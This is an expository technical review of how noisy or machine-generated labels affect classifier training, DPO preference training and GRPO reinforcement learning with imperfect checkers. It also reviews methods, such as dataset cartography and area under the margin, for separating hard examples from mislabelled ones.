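Many teams now ask a large language model to label their texts and then train a small classifier on those labels. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (Lu and Smith, 2025) compared such labels with human ones on film reviews (IMDB), product categories, political manifestos and offensive tweets. Two small Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, produced the labels, and the classifier was RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. The table gives RoBERTa's average accuracy over five runs.

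| Training labels | Film reviews | Products | Manifestos | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 93.8% | 96.3% | 83.6% | 91.1% |
| Qwen 3B | 93.3% | 66.1% | 66.0% | 86.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 93.0% | 92.7% | 71.5% | 83.9% |
| Qwen 7B, uncertain labels replaced | 93.3% | 91.8% | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Qwen 7B, inconsistent labels replaced | 93.5% | 95.1% | 81.6% | 89.2% |

Training on machine-written labels instead of human ones lowered classifiers' scores only slightly on film reviews, but by up to 30 points on other texts. It also made the classifiers less stable. On manifestos, five classifiers trained on human labels agreed on about 82% of the test texts, while five trained on the 7B model's labels agreed on only about 30%. Accuracy also stopped improving at a smaller amount of training data. Lu and Smith explain this by splitting the classifier's error into two parts: how far the language model's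 labels are from the truth, and how far the classifier is from the language model. More data reduces only the second part.

They tried two repairs, each of which replaced some of the language model's labels with human ones. The first, which they call filtering, replaced the labels of the 5% or 25% of texts on which the model was most uncertain. The second had the model label each text several times, with different examples in the prompt, and replaced the labels that changed. They state in the introduction that the two repairs recover only 60 to 75% of the gap to human labels, but their results support a figure like this only for the second, which recovered 57 to 84% of the gap in accuracy. Filtering recovered about a third of the small gap on film reviews, and on the other three datasets accuracy was slightly lower than with no repair. The model's uncertainty was apparently often low when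 its label was wrong. The paper doesn't state how many human labels the second repair used.

These errors are mostly systematic. Lu and Smith found that the language model and the classifier trained on its labels both did badly on the rarer classes. Retraining on the classifier's mistakes would probably miss many of these errors because the classifier has learned to reproduce them, as with the mislabelled "broke" reviews. Lu and Smith didn't retrain on errors, and they note that better language models may make their warning less relevant.

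### Spending outside help on the hardest prompts

A language model that trains repeatedly on its own unchecked output tends to get worse, an effect known as model collapse. In *Escaping Collapse*, Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025) argue that a small amount of outside help prevents this if it goes to the prompts the model fails on. One round of their procedure, which resembles boosting, works as follows.

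1. Sample k responses to every prompt from the current model and check them.
2. Where at least one response is correct, add it to the training data.
3. Send the remaining prompts to an outside source, such as human annotators, and add its answers without checking them. Together these answers get a fixed weight α.
4. Train the next model on all the data collected so far.

Suppose that at least a share β of the outside answers is correct in every round. Amin and colleagues prove that the model then answers all but a share ε of the prompts correctly after

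log(2/ε)/β + 2α/(βε) + 1

rounds, with high probability and for a large enough k. If only a tenth of the outside answers are right, and ε and α are both 0.05, this comes to 58 rounds. For 7,000 prompts, k would have to be about 170.

The wrong 90% does no lasting harm. Fewer prompts fail each round, but their total weight stays the same, so each new answer counts for more than earlier ones. When a prompt receives a correct answer, that answer outweighs the old mistakes, and the next model produces it often enough for sampling to find it. The check then confirms the answer, which enters the data as a verified example.

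The proof depends on strong assumptions:

- The model can reproduce the mix of responses in its training data exactly, however rarely a prompt occurs.
- Every response is either good or bad, and the check can tell which without error. This is realistic for arithmetic or for code with tests, but much less so for summaries.
- The outside source is right at least a share β of the time on any set of prompts, including the hardest ones left over.

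Amin and colleagues doubt that annotators who solved the easy prompts would do as well on the rest. They suggest that annotators could keep up by correcting the model's near misses as it improves. The second assumption is the main difference from ordinary retraining on errors, where nothing confirms that a label is right. The theorem therefore doesn't show that upweighting misclassified texts is safe, and it covers only the prompts used in training.

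The experiments used Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and short Python programs (MBPP). A second copy of the original model acted as the outside source and had a fixed number of attempts to divide among the prompts it received. When it received fewer prompts, it made more attempts at each, which kept its accuracy up as the problems became harder. In the first version, it passed on a wrong answer only for problems it never solved. In the second, half of the answers it supplied were wrong. The table gives accuracy on test problems after five rounds.

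| Training data | Mathematics | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Own responses, unchecked | 15.3% | 19.4% |
| Own correct responses only | 37.1% | 32.0% |
| With outside answers to random prompts, first version | 42.0% | 33.4% |
| With outside answers to failed prompts, first version | 44.6% | 32.8% |
| With outside answers to random prompts, second version | 42.6% | 31.8% |
| With outside answers to failed prompts, second version | 43.8% | 31.6% |

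Checking the model's own responses made the largest difference by far. On mathematics, outside answers to random prompts added about five points, and concentrating them on failed prompts added another 2.6 in the first version and 1.2 in the second. On programs, concentrating outside answers on failed prompts gave no advantage on test problems, although it raised accuracy on the training problems. Amin and colleagues suggest that 374 training problems may have been too few for the improvement to carry over to test problems.

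## Difficult examples in preference training and reinforcement learning

After a chat model has learned to imitate reference texts, developers usually train it further. In preference training, it learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model has judged one response better. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and a checker scores them. In both cases, a wrong judgement can look like a difficult example. All the experiments in this section use text.

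### Difficult preference pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common form of preference training. It starts from a model that can already follow instructions and keeps a frozen copy of it. For a prompt with a preferred response w and a rejected response l, the loss is

−log σ(m), where m = β × [log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − log(p(l)/p₀(l))].

Here p is a response's probability under the model in training, p₀ is its probability under the frozen copy, β is a small constant, and σ(m) is 1/(1 + exp(−m)). Before training, m is 0 and the loss is 0.69 for every pair. A pair whose loss is above 0.69 after training is the counterpart of a misclassified text, because the model has shifted towards the rejected response.

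Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, tested whether difficult pairs help. They first recorded how many training steps a model needed before m stayed above 0.4 for each of 300 pairs outside its training data. The pairs reached this point in much the same order across 40 runs with four models and different training samples. Measuring this for a whole dataset would take too long, so they used a score that was quicker to compute and gave nearly the same ranking, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.93.

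1. Split the dataset at random into two halves and train a model on each.
2. Compute the loss of every pair under the model that trained on the other half.
3. Repeat with two more random splits and average the three losses.

No model scores a pair that it has trained on, so memorisation can't hide a difficult pair or a wrong label.

Gao and colleagues then compared three ways of presenting the data: all pairs in random order (ordinary DPO), all pairs from lowest to highest loss, and only the easiest pairs in random order. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on two datasets. UltraFeedback-binarized is widely used and known to contain wrong preferences, while Argilla-dpo-mix-7k is smaller and cleaner. The third method kept the easiest 50% of pairs in UltraFeedback-binarized and the easiest 60% in Argilla-dpo-mix-7k. They measured the win rate, which is how often an automatic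 judge preferred the model's response to GPT-4 Turbo's on 805 prompts.

Leaving out the difficult pairs helped all four models on both datasets. On UltraFeedback, training on the difficult half lowered the win rate by 9.4% across the four models. The order of the easy pairs made little difference, so the gain came from leaving out the difficult ones.

The table gives results from a further comparison on UltraFeedback, with a different judge. The last row is Gao and colleagues' proposed method, Selective DPO, which trains on the easiest half of the examples, ordered from easy to difficult. The length-controlled rate corrects for the judge's preference for long responses.

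| Training | Mistral 7B, win rate | Mistral 7B, length-controlled | Llama 3 8B, win rate | Llama 3 8B, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 12.5% | 15.1% | 15.5% | 18.2% |
| DPO, suspect preferences reversed | 13.1% | 15.4% | 15.9% | 19.1% |
| DPO, every preference treated as 60% certain | 12.7% | 15.2% | 14.8% | 17.7% |
| Selective DPO | 28.9% | 27.1% | 25.3% | 24.9% |

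These gains are probably somewhat inflated. Gao and colleagues took most of the comparison figures from an earlier paper, and they chose the 50% cutoff based on their first experiment, which used prompts from the same benchmark. Correcting for length also reduces the gain, from 16.4 to 12.0 points for Mistral and from 9.8 to 6.7 for Llama.

Excluding difficult pairs can also lower performance, evidently because some of them are useful for training. Many involve mathematics, and on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, Mistral scored 30.4% after ordinary DPO, 28.6% after training on the easiest 60% of pairs, and only 14.5% after training on the easiest half. Part of the drop came from correct answers in the wrong format, and Gemma 2 9B lost less than a point.

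### Wrong preferences or too little capacity

Gao and colleagues argue that the difficult pairs do harm because they exceed the model's capacity, and that wrong preferences are not the main cause. To check this, they first reversed the preference in the most difficult 40% of the Argilla pairs, and performance fell as before.

Reversing all the difficult pairs can help only if more than half of them are mislabelled, because if a share w is mislabelled, reversing them all leaves a share 1 − w mislabelled. At least 20% of the whole dataset would then have to be wrong, which is unlikely for the cleaner of the two datasets. The result therefore rules out only that most of the difficult pairs were mislabelled. A minority could still have been mislabelled and harmful.

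The second row of the table is a better test because it uses UltraFeedback and reverses only the preferences that a separate reward model flags as wrong. Reversing them raised the win rate by just 0.4 to 0.6 points. However, this method misses some errors and may reverse some preferences that were right.

The most direct evidence for the capacity explanation comes from training three sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model on the Argilla pairs from easy to difficult. The best stopping point was after 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion and 81% for the 14-billion. If a fixed set of wrong preferences caused all the harm, a larger model should not benefit from training on more of the ranking. But each model's ranking came from its own losses, and a better model may rank wrong preferences closer to the end, just as a better classifier leaves fewer hard examples in its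 error set. This would also delay the best stopping point. Training all three models on the same ranking would help separate the two explanations.

Gao and colleagues also read a few of the Argilla pairs. The three they show from near the point where performance began to fall were correctly labelled but difficult; they included a sum with fifteen-digit numbers and a translation from Japanese into Filipino. Of the three with the highest loss, they judged two to be mislabelled. In one of these, the prompt is a request to punctuate a short phrase. The rejected response supplies only the punctuation, while the preferred one adds a long, unrequested description of the Alaskan coast.

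The harm was also larger on UltraFeedback, the dataset known to contain wrong preferences. The datasets differ in other ways too, but one would expect this result if both causes contributed, with pairs beyond the model's capacity in the middle of the ranking and more wrong preferences towards the end. If so, discarding everything above a cutoff works without identifying either kind of pair, but it loses pairs that a larger model could use and mislabelled pairs that someone could correct.

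### Three reasons why a problem goes unsolved

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the human judgement with an automatic check. The model writes a group of responses to each problem, and a program compares each final answer with a reference answer or runs tests on the code. A response that passes gets a reward of 1, and any other gets 0. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used version, then computes an advantage for each response:

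advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every response to a problem gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Suppose the problem asks for the probability that two dice add up to 7, which is 1/6. The model writes eight responses, and all eight get a reward of 0. This could happen for at least three reasons.

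| Reason | Reference answer | What the eight responses contain | What happens if one response later passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem is hard | 1/6 | Eight wrong answers | A right answer becomes more likely |
| The reference answer is wrong | 1/12 | Six right answers, two wrong | A wrong answer becomes more likely, and right ones less likely |
| The checker accepts only one format | 1/6 | Six right answers written as "6/36", two wrong | The accepted format becomes more likely, and right answers in other formats less likely |

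While all the rewards are 0, the three cases look identical and none of them affects the model. They differ once a response passes. If one response in eight passes, its advantage is 2.65 and that of each of the others is −0.38. In general, a rewarded response has an advantage of √((1 − q)/q), where q is the share of the group that passed, so GRPO reinforces rare successes most strongly. This resembles the upweighting of misclassified texts and has the same weakness. A response that happens to match a wrong reference answer is reinforced as strongly as a rare correct solution to a hard problem.

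Checkers can make frequent errors. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, cite an analysis in which over 38% of the responses that a rule-based checker marked wrong were right. Language models used as checkers tend instead to accept wrong responses. Cai and colleagues cite false acceptance rates of 35% to 66.8% when a response merely opened with a phrase such as "Let's solve this problem step by step".

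As a model improves, problems with wrong reference answers should make up a growing share of those it fails to solve, because it learns to solve the hard problems but still rarely matches the wrong answers. The same should be true of mislabeled texts among a classifier's errors. Guo's ImageNet result also suggests this pattern, but it concerns images and test data.

### Training on wrong reference answers

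Several studies had suggested that reinforcement learning tolerates wrong answers well. In one, a model trained entirely on supposedly wrong answers scored within 5 points of a model trained on correct ones on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) found that many of these supposedly wrong answers were right, including eight in a first sample of 20. Some problems had several valid answers, but the dataset recorded only one. In other cases, a program had failed to recognise a correct answer written in an equivalent format.

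They cleaned the set of wrong answers in four steps.

1. GPT-5 Pro listed all the correct answers to each problem.
2. A program removed every supposedly wrong answer that matched one of them.
3. GPT-5 looked for further matches that the program had missed because of formatting.
4. Zhu and Kang read 100 of the results, added any mistakes they found to GPT-5's instructions, and repeated the check on a new sample.

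The last sample of 100 contained no errors, so the true error rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence. The procedure removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems whose recorded answers were almost all wrong. GPT-5 Pro's mistakes matter little, because a falsely listed answer can only remove a problem from the set.

Zhu and Kang then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on different mixtures of right and wrong answers. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose, by an average of 1.5 points at 10% and 9.8 points at 100%. The largest loss, 11.4 points, was on AIME, an American mathematics competition. In their main experiment, the loss for the same comparison was 10.0 points. The 2024 and 2025 AIME exams contain only 60 problems in total, so 10 points is six problems, and the 1.4-point difference between the two results probably means little.

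Even after training with only wrong answers, the model did slightly better than before when it had one attempt at each problem. It did about as well as a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box, so it had probably learned little besides the format. With several attempts, it solved fewer problems than it had before this training.

The wrong reference answers came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own mistakes, so they were a form of systematic noise. During training, the model's average reward was 149% higher on these answers than on correct ones, because it was already inclined to make the same mistakes. An engineer watching only the reward would conclude that training was going unusually well. Problems with these wrong answers would also rarely appear among the unsolved ones, so a search for failures would miss most of them. Using random whole numbers as reference answers did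 even more damage, leaving the model's accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points lower than before this training.

Natural errors had a similar effect. BIRD is a dataset of questions about databases, each with an SQL query that should return the answer. Zhu and Kang took 600 of its training questions, corrected the 372 (62%) that had errors, and had a second person verify each correction. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original questions than on the corrected ones. Since the 600 questions were a random sample, the 62% estimates the error rate of the whole dataset and doesn't show whether errors are more common among the questions that models never solve.

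### Which error rates allow learning

A theoretical analysis reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe a checker by two rates: how often it accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. The difference between them is J. If p is the share of the model's responses to a problem that are wrong, then in a simplified model of GRPO it changes over time at the rate

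−η × (J/s) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, wrong responses die out. If J is zero, nothing changes on average, and if J is negative, wrong responses take over. Rad and colleagues also trained Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python programs with artificially corrupted rewards. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as the formula predicts.

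They conclude that noise with a positive J slows learning but doesn't change its final result, and estimate that training takes about twice as long when J is 0.5. Their formulas for late training suggest that the delay can be much longer if the checker rejects some right answers. If it rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, cutting the share of wrong responses to 1% would take roughly three times as long as with a perfect checker, and cutting it to 0.1% about nine times as long. Slower learning lowers the accuracy reached in a training run of fixed length.

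The theory is easier to reconcile with Zhu and Kang's results if J is calculated separately for each problem. When the reference answer is wrong, the checker never accepts a right response, so the first rate is zero. J is then zero if no response matches the wrong answer and negative if some do. A dataset with 10% wrong reference answers can therefore have a clearly positive average J while the model gets worse on some of the affected problems.

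Cai and colleagues try to correct for checker errors without finding them individually. Let a be the rate at which the checker accepts wrong answers and b the rate at which it rejects right ones. Their backward correction replaces each reward R with

(R − a) / (1 − a − b).

If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, an accepted response counts as 1.29 and a rejected one as −0.14. Right responses then average 1 and wrong ones 0, as with a perfect checker. The correction requires knowing both a and b, and their sum must be below 1, which means J must be positive. Applying GRPO's normalisation afterwards would cancel the correction, because the advantages don't change when all rewards are multiplied by the same positive constant or have the same constant added. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values in place of the advantages. Their forward correction needs only b, and gives an accepted response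 a weight of b and a rejected one a weight of b − 1. On average, right responses then have no effect and wrong ones become less likely.

The table compares the error rates in these experiments with two invented cases of a wrong reference answer.

| Situation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, main test | 80% | 10% | 0.70 |
| Cai and colleagues, uneven test, safe formats | 95% | 20% | 0.75 |
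| Cai and colleagues, uneven test, risky formats | 55% | 20% | 0.35 |
| Wrong reference answer that no response matches | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Wrong reference answer that a tenth of wrong responses match | 0% | 10% | −0.10 |

In the main test, both corrections improved on uncorrected training and came close to the results with perfect rewards for the Qwen and Llama models. In the uneven test, the error rate depended on the format of the response, and a given response always got the same verdict. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 20.3% before training to 17.6% after uncorrected training, but rose to 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward correction. J was positive for every format, so the theory of Rad and colleagues would predict slower learning, not a decline. A positive J therefore doesn't guarantee improvement in a real training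 run.

Cai and colleagues also tested the forward correction on a real rule-based checker. They estimated b during training by having a small language model re-examine some of the rejected responses. Across four models, average accuracy was 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than with the uncorrected checker.

The correction does not work for wrong reference answers. When Zhu and Kang gave it the true noise rate for a dataset with 50% wrong answers, it did not consistently improve on plain GRPO. Neither did four other modified algorithms, and all five finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below plain GRPO trained on correct answers. Models trained with the forward correction on the uncorrected BIRD questions scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below models trained on the corrected questions. This is understandable, because the correction uses a single error rate for the whole dataset, and we can't tell from that rate which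 problems have a negative J.

Training thus still works at fairly high error rates when the checker's mistakes are scattered across the responses to each problem. When the reference answer was wrong, only correcting it helped in these experiments.

### Selecting tasks by observed improvement

Even with a perfect checker, GRPO learns slowly from very hard problems. In the model of Rad and colleagues, the speed of learning with such a checker is proportional to [p(1 − p)]^1.5, which is highest when half of the responses are wrong. It is about 12 times lower when 95% are wrong and 127 times lower when 99% are. If the model can never produce a right answer, sampling more responses does not help. Many training methods therefore favour problems with a medium success rate.

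Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solvability*, argue that the current success rate is an incomplete guide, because two problems with the same rate can respond very differently to training. They tracked success rates on 2,048 mathematics problems while training Qwen3-1.7B for 20 passes. The rates rose steadily on some problems, stayed near zero on others and fell on a few. When they trained the model again on different samples, the 256 shared problems mostly behaved the same way. After they grouped the problems into learnable and not learnable, agreement was 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Training on only the learnable 41% reached the same accuracy as training on all the problems, in 3.6 times fewer steps.

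A full training run is too expensive as a way to choose data for that same run. Their method, TrajVal, instead trains a copy of the model on about 3% of the problems and tests all the problems before and after. Each problem gets a score of

s = (1 − success rate before) × (improvement, or 0 if there was none).

A problem's sampling weight is s^0.3, with a minimum of 0.05 so that every problem can still be sampled. The following cases are invented.

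| Problem | Before | After | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, but the model is starting to solve it | 0% | 25% | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Half solved | 50% | 75% | 0.125 | 0.54 |
| Nearly mastered | 95% | 100% | 0.0025 | 0.17 |
| Never solved, for any reason | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.05 |
| Wrong reference answer that matches a common mistake | 20% | 45% | 0.20 | 0.62 |

With TrajVal, the peak accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 39.7% to 41.1%, and that of Qwen3-4B from 50.6% to 51.9%. On logic puzzles, the gains were 0.8 and 2.1 points. All four models matched the peak accuracy of ordinary training in 40 to 74% as many steps. Each result is the average of only two runs, so the accuracy gains are less certain than the reduction in steps, which was consistent across models.

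The score gives little weight to problems that the model never solves, including those with a wrong reference answer that it never matches. As the last row of the table shows, it doesn't protect against wrong answers that the model learns to repeat. The success rate is measured against the recorded answer, so repeating a wrong one more often counts as improvement. Zhu and Kang's data suggest that this could happen when the reference answers come from a similar model.

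### The case for the hardest problems

Zhou and colleagues' own data provide some of the strongest support for training on hard problems. They divided the problems into thirds by initial success rate, split each third in half by short-run improvement, and trained Qwen3-1.7B separately on each half. The table gives the peak accuracy.

| Initial success rate | Mathematics, less improvement | Mathematics, more improvement | Logic, less improvement | Logic, more improvement |
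|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 33.8% | 43.4% | 12.4% | 15.2% |
| Middle third | 36.1% | 39.1% | 13.4% | 15.0% |
| Highest third | 38.7% | 39.8% | 19.4% | 19.8% |

In mathematics, the more responsive half of the hardest third reached a higher peak accuracy than any easier group, while the less responsive half produced the worst result. The model had initially solved about 0.15% of attempts in each half. Training on the more responsive hard problems took longer to raise accuracy, which averaged 35.5% over the whole run, compared with 38.1% for the more responsive half of the easiest third. On logic puzzles, the easiest third gave the best results among both the more and the less responsive halves, so the advantage of hard problems doesn't extend to every task.

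Another comparison supports giving harder problems more weight. When Zhou and colleagues weighted mathematics problems only by how much their initial success rate could improve, peak accuracy was 40.8%. This weighting achieved about 85% of the full method's gain in accuracy, but needed more steps to match ordinary training.

The poor half of the hardest third could contain problems beyond the model's capacity, wrong reference answers or right answers that the checker rejected. We can't tell these apart from the success rates, but we could by reading a sample of the problems. Reinforcement learning has nothing to reward if the model never finds the right answer, so the reading would also show which problems are worth outside help, such as the human- or machine-written answers that Amin and colleagues supplied for failed prompts.

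## Telling hard from wrong by how training proceeds

Reading suspect examples one by one is slow, but training already produces some evidence about them. A model makes a prediction for every example in every epoch (one full pass over the data), and a program can log these predictions with little overhead. This record, called the training dynamics, shows when the model's predictions began to match each label and whether they kept matching it. Several methods use it to separate hard examples from mislabelled ones.

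These methods rely on networks tending to fit regular examples before wrong labels. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, explain this with a photograph of a bird mislabelled "dog". Training on this photograph pushes the network towards predicting "dog" for it, but training on correctly labelled photographs of similar birds pushes that prediction towards "bird", because the photographs look much the same. The network will predict "dog" only once it has memorised the mislabelled photograph.

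The approach may struggle with a correctly labelled text that is the only one of its kind. A wrong label takes a long time to fit because similar examples don't support it, and a unique text has no similar examples to support its label.

### Loss, mean and variability

The simplest measure is the loss at the end of training. Two others describe the whole path. If p₁ to p_E are the probabilities that the model gives to the recorded label after each of E epochs, then

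mean μ = (p₁ + … + p_E) / E,

variability σ = √([(p₁ − μ)² + … + (p_E − μ)²] / E).

Suppose three reviews are labelled "negative". Text A, "This kettle lasted two whole weeks", is hard, but the model is learning it. Text B, "Boils fast, pours cleanly, would buy again", is mislabelled. Text C, the dataset's only complaint in Scots dialect, is correctly labelled, but the model hasn't learned it yet. The probabilities are invented.

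| Text | Probability of "negative" over four epochs | Final loss | Mean | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: hard, being learned | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60, 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.450 | 0.269 |
| B: mislabelled | 0.10, 0.08, 0.05, 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.070 | 0.021 |
| C: rare and correct, not yet learned | 0.10, 0.08, 0.07, 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.075 | 0.018 |

Text A differs clearly from B and C on every measure, and its variability is more than ten times theirs. B and C have the same final loss and almost the same mean and variability, so no cutoff on any of these numbers could reliably remove B and keep C. Training for longer might not help, because a large network eventually memorises both.

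### Mapping a text dataset

In *Dataset Cartography* (2020), Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues mapped training examples by their mean and variability. They trained RoBERTa-large on four English text datasets, including SNLI, MultiNLI and WinoGrande, where the task in WinoGrande is to fill a gap in a sentence with one of two names or nouns. Most examples had a high mean and low variability, which they called easy to learn. They called examples with a low mean and low variability hard to learn. Examples with high variability were called ambiguous because the model's output varied during training, whether or not annotators would disagree about the label. Text A would be ambiguous, and B and C would both be hard to learn.

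Many hard-to-learn examples turned out to be mislabeled. In one WinoGrande example, Amy's handwriting is meticulous and Cynthia's is sloppy, but the label names Amy as the careless one. The hard-to-learn region was much sparser in WinoGrande than in SNLI. Swayamdipta and colleagues think this may be because WinoGrande's makers checked its labels rigorously.

They then trained new models on only a third of each dataset and tested them on data from the same source and from a new source.

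| Training data | WinoGrande, same source | WinoGrande, new source | SNLI, same source | SNLI, new source | MultiNLI, same source | MultiNLI, new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 79.7% | 86.0% | 92.0% | 61.8% | 90.2% | 65.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% | 91.3% | 60.4% | 89.8% | 64.6% |
| Hardest third to learn | 77.9% | 87.2% | 91.8% | 62.0% | 89.5% | 65.3% |
| Most variable third | 78.7% | 87.6% | 92.2% | 63.5% | 90.1% | 66.9% |

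The hardest third did better than a random third on all three new sources, even though it contained many of the wrong labels. Stacey and colleagues gained nothing from adding misclassified SNLI pairs, but wrong labels probably made up a much larger share of those pairs, which could explain the difference. If 4% of SNLI's labels are wrong and all of them fall in the hardest third, they make up 12% of that third, compared with about half of the misclassified pairs.

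Training on the most variable third did better still on the new sources, beating the full dataset by 1.6 to 1.9 points. The SNLI and MultiNLI figures are the best of three runs, so they are slightly too high, but the direction is the same on all three datasets. An engineer who wants more training on difficult texts could therefore favour those on which the model's predictions vary most during training. This keeps A and leaves out B, but it also leaves out C.

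On WinoGrande, however, training only on the most variable examples failed altogether when they made up less than a quarter of the dataset. Replacing a few of them with easy ones fixed this but lowered accuracy on the new source.

### Area under the margin

Pleiss and colleagues proposed a measure that compares the recorded label with its strongest rival. A network first computes a raw score for each label, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The margin in epoch t is

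M_t = (logit of the recorded label) − (highest logit among the other labels),

and the area under the margin, or AUM, is the average of M_t over all epochs. It is positive if the network mostly favoured the recorded label and negative if it mostly favoured another.

With two labels, the margin equals ln(p / (1 − p)), so we can compute the AUM of the three reviews from the table. It is −0.31 for A, −2.63 for B and −2.54 for C, so B and C are again nearly equal. Some later papers compute the margin from probabilities instead of logits. With two labels, the AUM is then 2μ − 1, which ranks examples in the same order as the mean.

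A cutoff at zero would discard even text A, which the model misclassified in the first two epochs. It would also discard many correctly labelled examples in real data. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, up to 40% of the correctly labelled images had a negative AUM when 40% of the labels were wrong. Pleiss and colleagues therefore use the data to choose the cutoff.

1. Invent an extra label that fits no example, and assign it to a random N/(c + 1) of the examples, where N is the number of examples and c the number of real labels.
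2. Train the network and record every margin. Stop at the first scheduled drop in the learning rate, before the network memorises much.
3. Find the AUM that 99% of the relabelled examples don't exceed.
4. Flag every other example with an AUM at or below this value.
5. Repeat with a different random selection, in order to judge the examples that carried the extra label the first time.

The network can learn the extra label only by memorising individual examples, so the relabelled examples resemble mislabelled ones. But the network would also have to memorise text C, so C would probably fall below the cutoff too.

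The method worked well on images with random noise. With 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 replaced at random, ordinary training gave a test error of 43.3%. Discarding the flagged images reduced this to 12.5%, close to the 9.7% of a network trained on only the correctly labelled images. Precision (the share of flagged images with wrong labels) and recall (the share of wrong labels flagged) were consistently 90% or higher at high noise rates. Datasets with many classes and low noise rates were hardest, and most benchmark text datasets have low noise rates.

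Discarding 13% of the images in the original CIFAR-100, without added noise, also lowered the test error, by 1.2 points. These results show that the discarded images did more harm than good as a group, but not how many of them were valuable hard examples.

### Hardness and noise under controlled conditions

To count the hard examples that a filter discards, we need to know which examples are hard, and ordinary datasets don't record this. Forouzesh and Thiran (2023) therefore made images hard on purpose in *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples*. They built three datasets from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

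- *Scarcity.* Each step up in hardness halves the number of images in a class, so the hardest classes have a sixteenth as many images as the easiest.
- *Variety.* All classes are the same size, but in the easiest classes fifteen of every sixteen images are rotated, flipped or otherwise altered copies of another. In the hardest classes every image is a different photograph.
- *Closeness to the boundary.* Small changes move each image towards the point where a strong classifier would change its answer, without passing it. Harder classes get larger changes.

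Each dataset crosses five levels of hardness with five levels of label noise, from none to a 40% chance of a random label. About 20% of all labels are wrong.

The loss rose with noise, as expected, but it also rose with all three kinds of hardness. Most other measures behaved similarly, including the loss summed over all epochs, AUM, and the share of epochs in which the prediction matched the label. The argument about support from similar examples would predict this, because scarcity and variety leave an image with fewer similar images that share its label, and an image near the boundary resembles images with a different label.

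Forouzesh and Thiran found one measure, which they call the static centroid distance, that rose with noise but not with hardness. They train the network until it classifies half of the training data correctly, then take its feature vector for each image, the internal description its last layer uses to make a prediction. They average the vectors of all images with the same recorded label to get the centre of that class. The measure is the distance between an image's vector and the centre of its recorded class.

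In the experiments, the vectors of hard images moved closer to each other during training, while those of mislabelled images often didn't, because such images look unlike the rest of their supposed class. The difference was largest around the middle of training. An earlier version of the measure computed the centre mainly from images the network assigned to the class. This version rose with hardness as well as noise, probably because a network recognises few members of a class it hasn't learned.

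To separate all three groups, Forouzesh and Thiran combined the distance with the share of epochs in which the prediction matched the label. They fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which assumes that the points form several bell-shaped clusters and estimates the position and shape of each. Easy images form a cluster with many matches and a short distance, mislabelled ones form a cluster with few matches and a long distance, and hard ones lie between them. Three clusters are needed because, with only two, the model puts most of the hard and mislabelled images together.

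Each cell below gives the share of wrong labels that a method removed, followed by the share of the hardest correctly labelled images that it kept.

| Method | Scarcity | Variety | Closeness to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the half with the highest loss | 69%, 3% | 73%, 38% | 82%, 46% |
| Discard the half with the lowest AUM | 86%, 0.1% | 90%, 37% | 99%, 51% |
| Mixture model on summed loss | 52%, 12% | 63%, 69% | 97%, 70% |
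| Mixture model with the earlier centre distance | 30%, 73% | 41%, 50% | 38%, 67% |
| Mixture model with the static centroid distance | 46%, 61% | 43%, 68% | 68%, 77% |

In the scarcity dataset, the AUM filter removed most of the wrong labels, but also nearly every image from the hardest classes. This version of the filter was harsh because it set its cutoff at the median instead of using deliberately relabelled examples, so it had to discard half of the data when only a fifth of the labels were wrong. The paper's formula for AUM also uses the network's predicted label in place of the recorded one, which is probably a slip but adds some doubt about what the row measures.

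The next table gives the test accuracy of networks trained on the data each method kept. Animal-10N and CIFAR-10N are image datasets with natural labelling errors.

| Method | Scarcity | Variety | Closeness to the boundary | Animal-10N | CIFAR-10N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half with the lowest loss | 25.8% | 42.7% | 43.3% | 80.3% | 85.5% |
| Half with the highest AUM | 23.9% | 44.4% | 47.7% | 76.3% | 81.9% |
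| Summed loss | 30.3% | 45.6% | 50.7% | 82.8% | 86.2% |
| Earlier centre distance | 32.1% | 38.8% | 43.2% | 83.1% | 89.4% |
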